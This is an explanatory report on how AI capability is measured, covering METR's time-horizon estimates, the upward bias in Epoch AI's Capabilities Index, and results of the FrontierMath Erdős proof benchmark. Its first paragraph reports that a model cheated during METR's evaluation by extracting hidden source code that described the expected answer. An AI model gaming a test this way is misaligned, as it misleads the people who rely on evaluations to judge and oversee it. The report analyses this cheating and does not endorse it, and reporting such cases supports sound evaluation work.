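Measurement has become harder as models have improved. METR warns on its tracker that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. It measured human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other times are estimates. METR (2026) also detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated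 horizon depended heavily on how METR counted runs with cheating. METR (2026) used only five tasks in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

METR's update of November 20, 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand, from The Information, that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal adds that the models still did worse than people on work that requires judgment.

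Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such horizons greatly overstate what AI does in practice. He compares them with OpenAI and Google data on how their staff use AI, and says that OpenAI's real horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. The gap he describes comes mainly from the type of task, since benchmarks favor work that a program can grade, so retesting on more tasks of the same type would not reduce it. If the gap is growing, as Naam claims, the trend also overstates how fast AI is improving in practice.

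### Combining many benchmarks

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines 59 benchmarks into one score for each of 264 models. It leaves out models with fewer than four results. Luck on one test has little effect on the score of a model with many results, so the winner's curse should inflate the top scores on the index less than the top scores on a single benchmark.

However, the index uses each model's highest score on each benchmark across settings and hosting companies. Epoch AI does this to capture the upper end of a model's abilities, and it also avoids scores that are too low because of a host's faults. But taking the highest score favors results that noise has raised. Suppose a model has five equally good settings, and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score is then 2.3 points too high on average. Averaging over 20 benchmarks reduces the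 random variation to 0.3 points but leaves the 2.3 points of bias, because the bias is upward on every benchmark.

This bias cancels out when the models being compared all have five settings. But if old models have one setting and new ones have six, as Astra does on ARC-AGI-3, luck alone adds about 2.5 points to the new models' scores. Having more settings may also be a real advantage, because users can choose the one that suits their task.

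### Proofs and the missing count of attempts

Computer-checked proofs have almost no measurement noise. If the program Lean accepts a proof, and the formal statement matches the original problem, the theorem is true even if the model found the proof on its thousandth try. Selection therefore cannot overstate the result, though it can overstate how often the model succeeds.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged failed attempts at other major problems, but the company did not say how many there were or what they cost. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". Their benchmark supplies the denominator. Bloom runs a website that collects the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and from the 652 that were still open he chose the most interesting and difficult.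 They became 68 conjectures in Lean. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time, and it succeeds if it proves or disproves the conjecture.

GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models resolved none. Astra also disproved a third in this run, but the researchers did not count it because it cost $405, which was over budget. The overspending went unnoticed during the run because they had metered Astra at another model's lower prices. A laboratory that set its budget after seeing the results could have reported three.

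Two successes to none could easily be chance, so the repeated attempts are more informative.

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts by Astra | Leaving out one success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

The last column leaves out one success because a problem needs at least one to appear in the table. Astra's results on problems 74 and 126, the two that count towards its score, were clearly not luck. Its chance of solving problem 548 or 571 in a single attempt may be well below one in three. The attempts had different budgets and harness settings, so these fractions are only rough guides.

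The five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing, or about $44,000 each. The official run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Another 56 conjectures remained unsolved after 172 completed attempts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) concludes that breakthroughs of this kind are "real but still fairly uncommon".

The score may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but run out of money before translating it into Lean. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem, the ordinary proof was 18 pages, but a later Lean version needed 1.2 million lines of code.

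By October 29, 2026, the number of solved conjectures had risen to 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

| What the count includes | Solved | Share of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's official run, one attempt per conjecture | 2 | 3% |
| All of Epoch AI's attempts with Astra by the time of the paper | 5 | 7% |
| Solutions by anyone, with or without AI, by October 29 | 17 | 25% |

The more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released in October solved many of the 17. The rise from 3% to 25% does not measure how much AI improved between August and October, because the official run includes every failure and the last row includes none.
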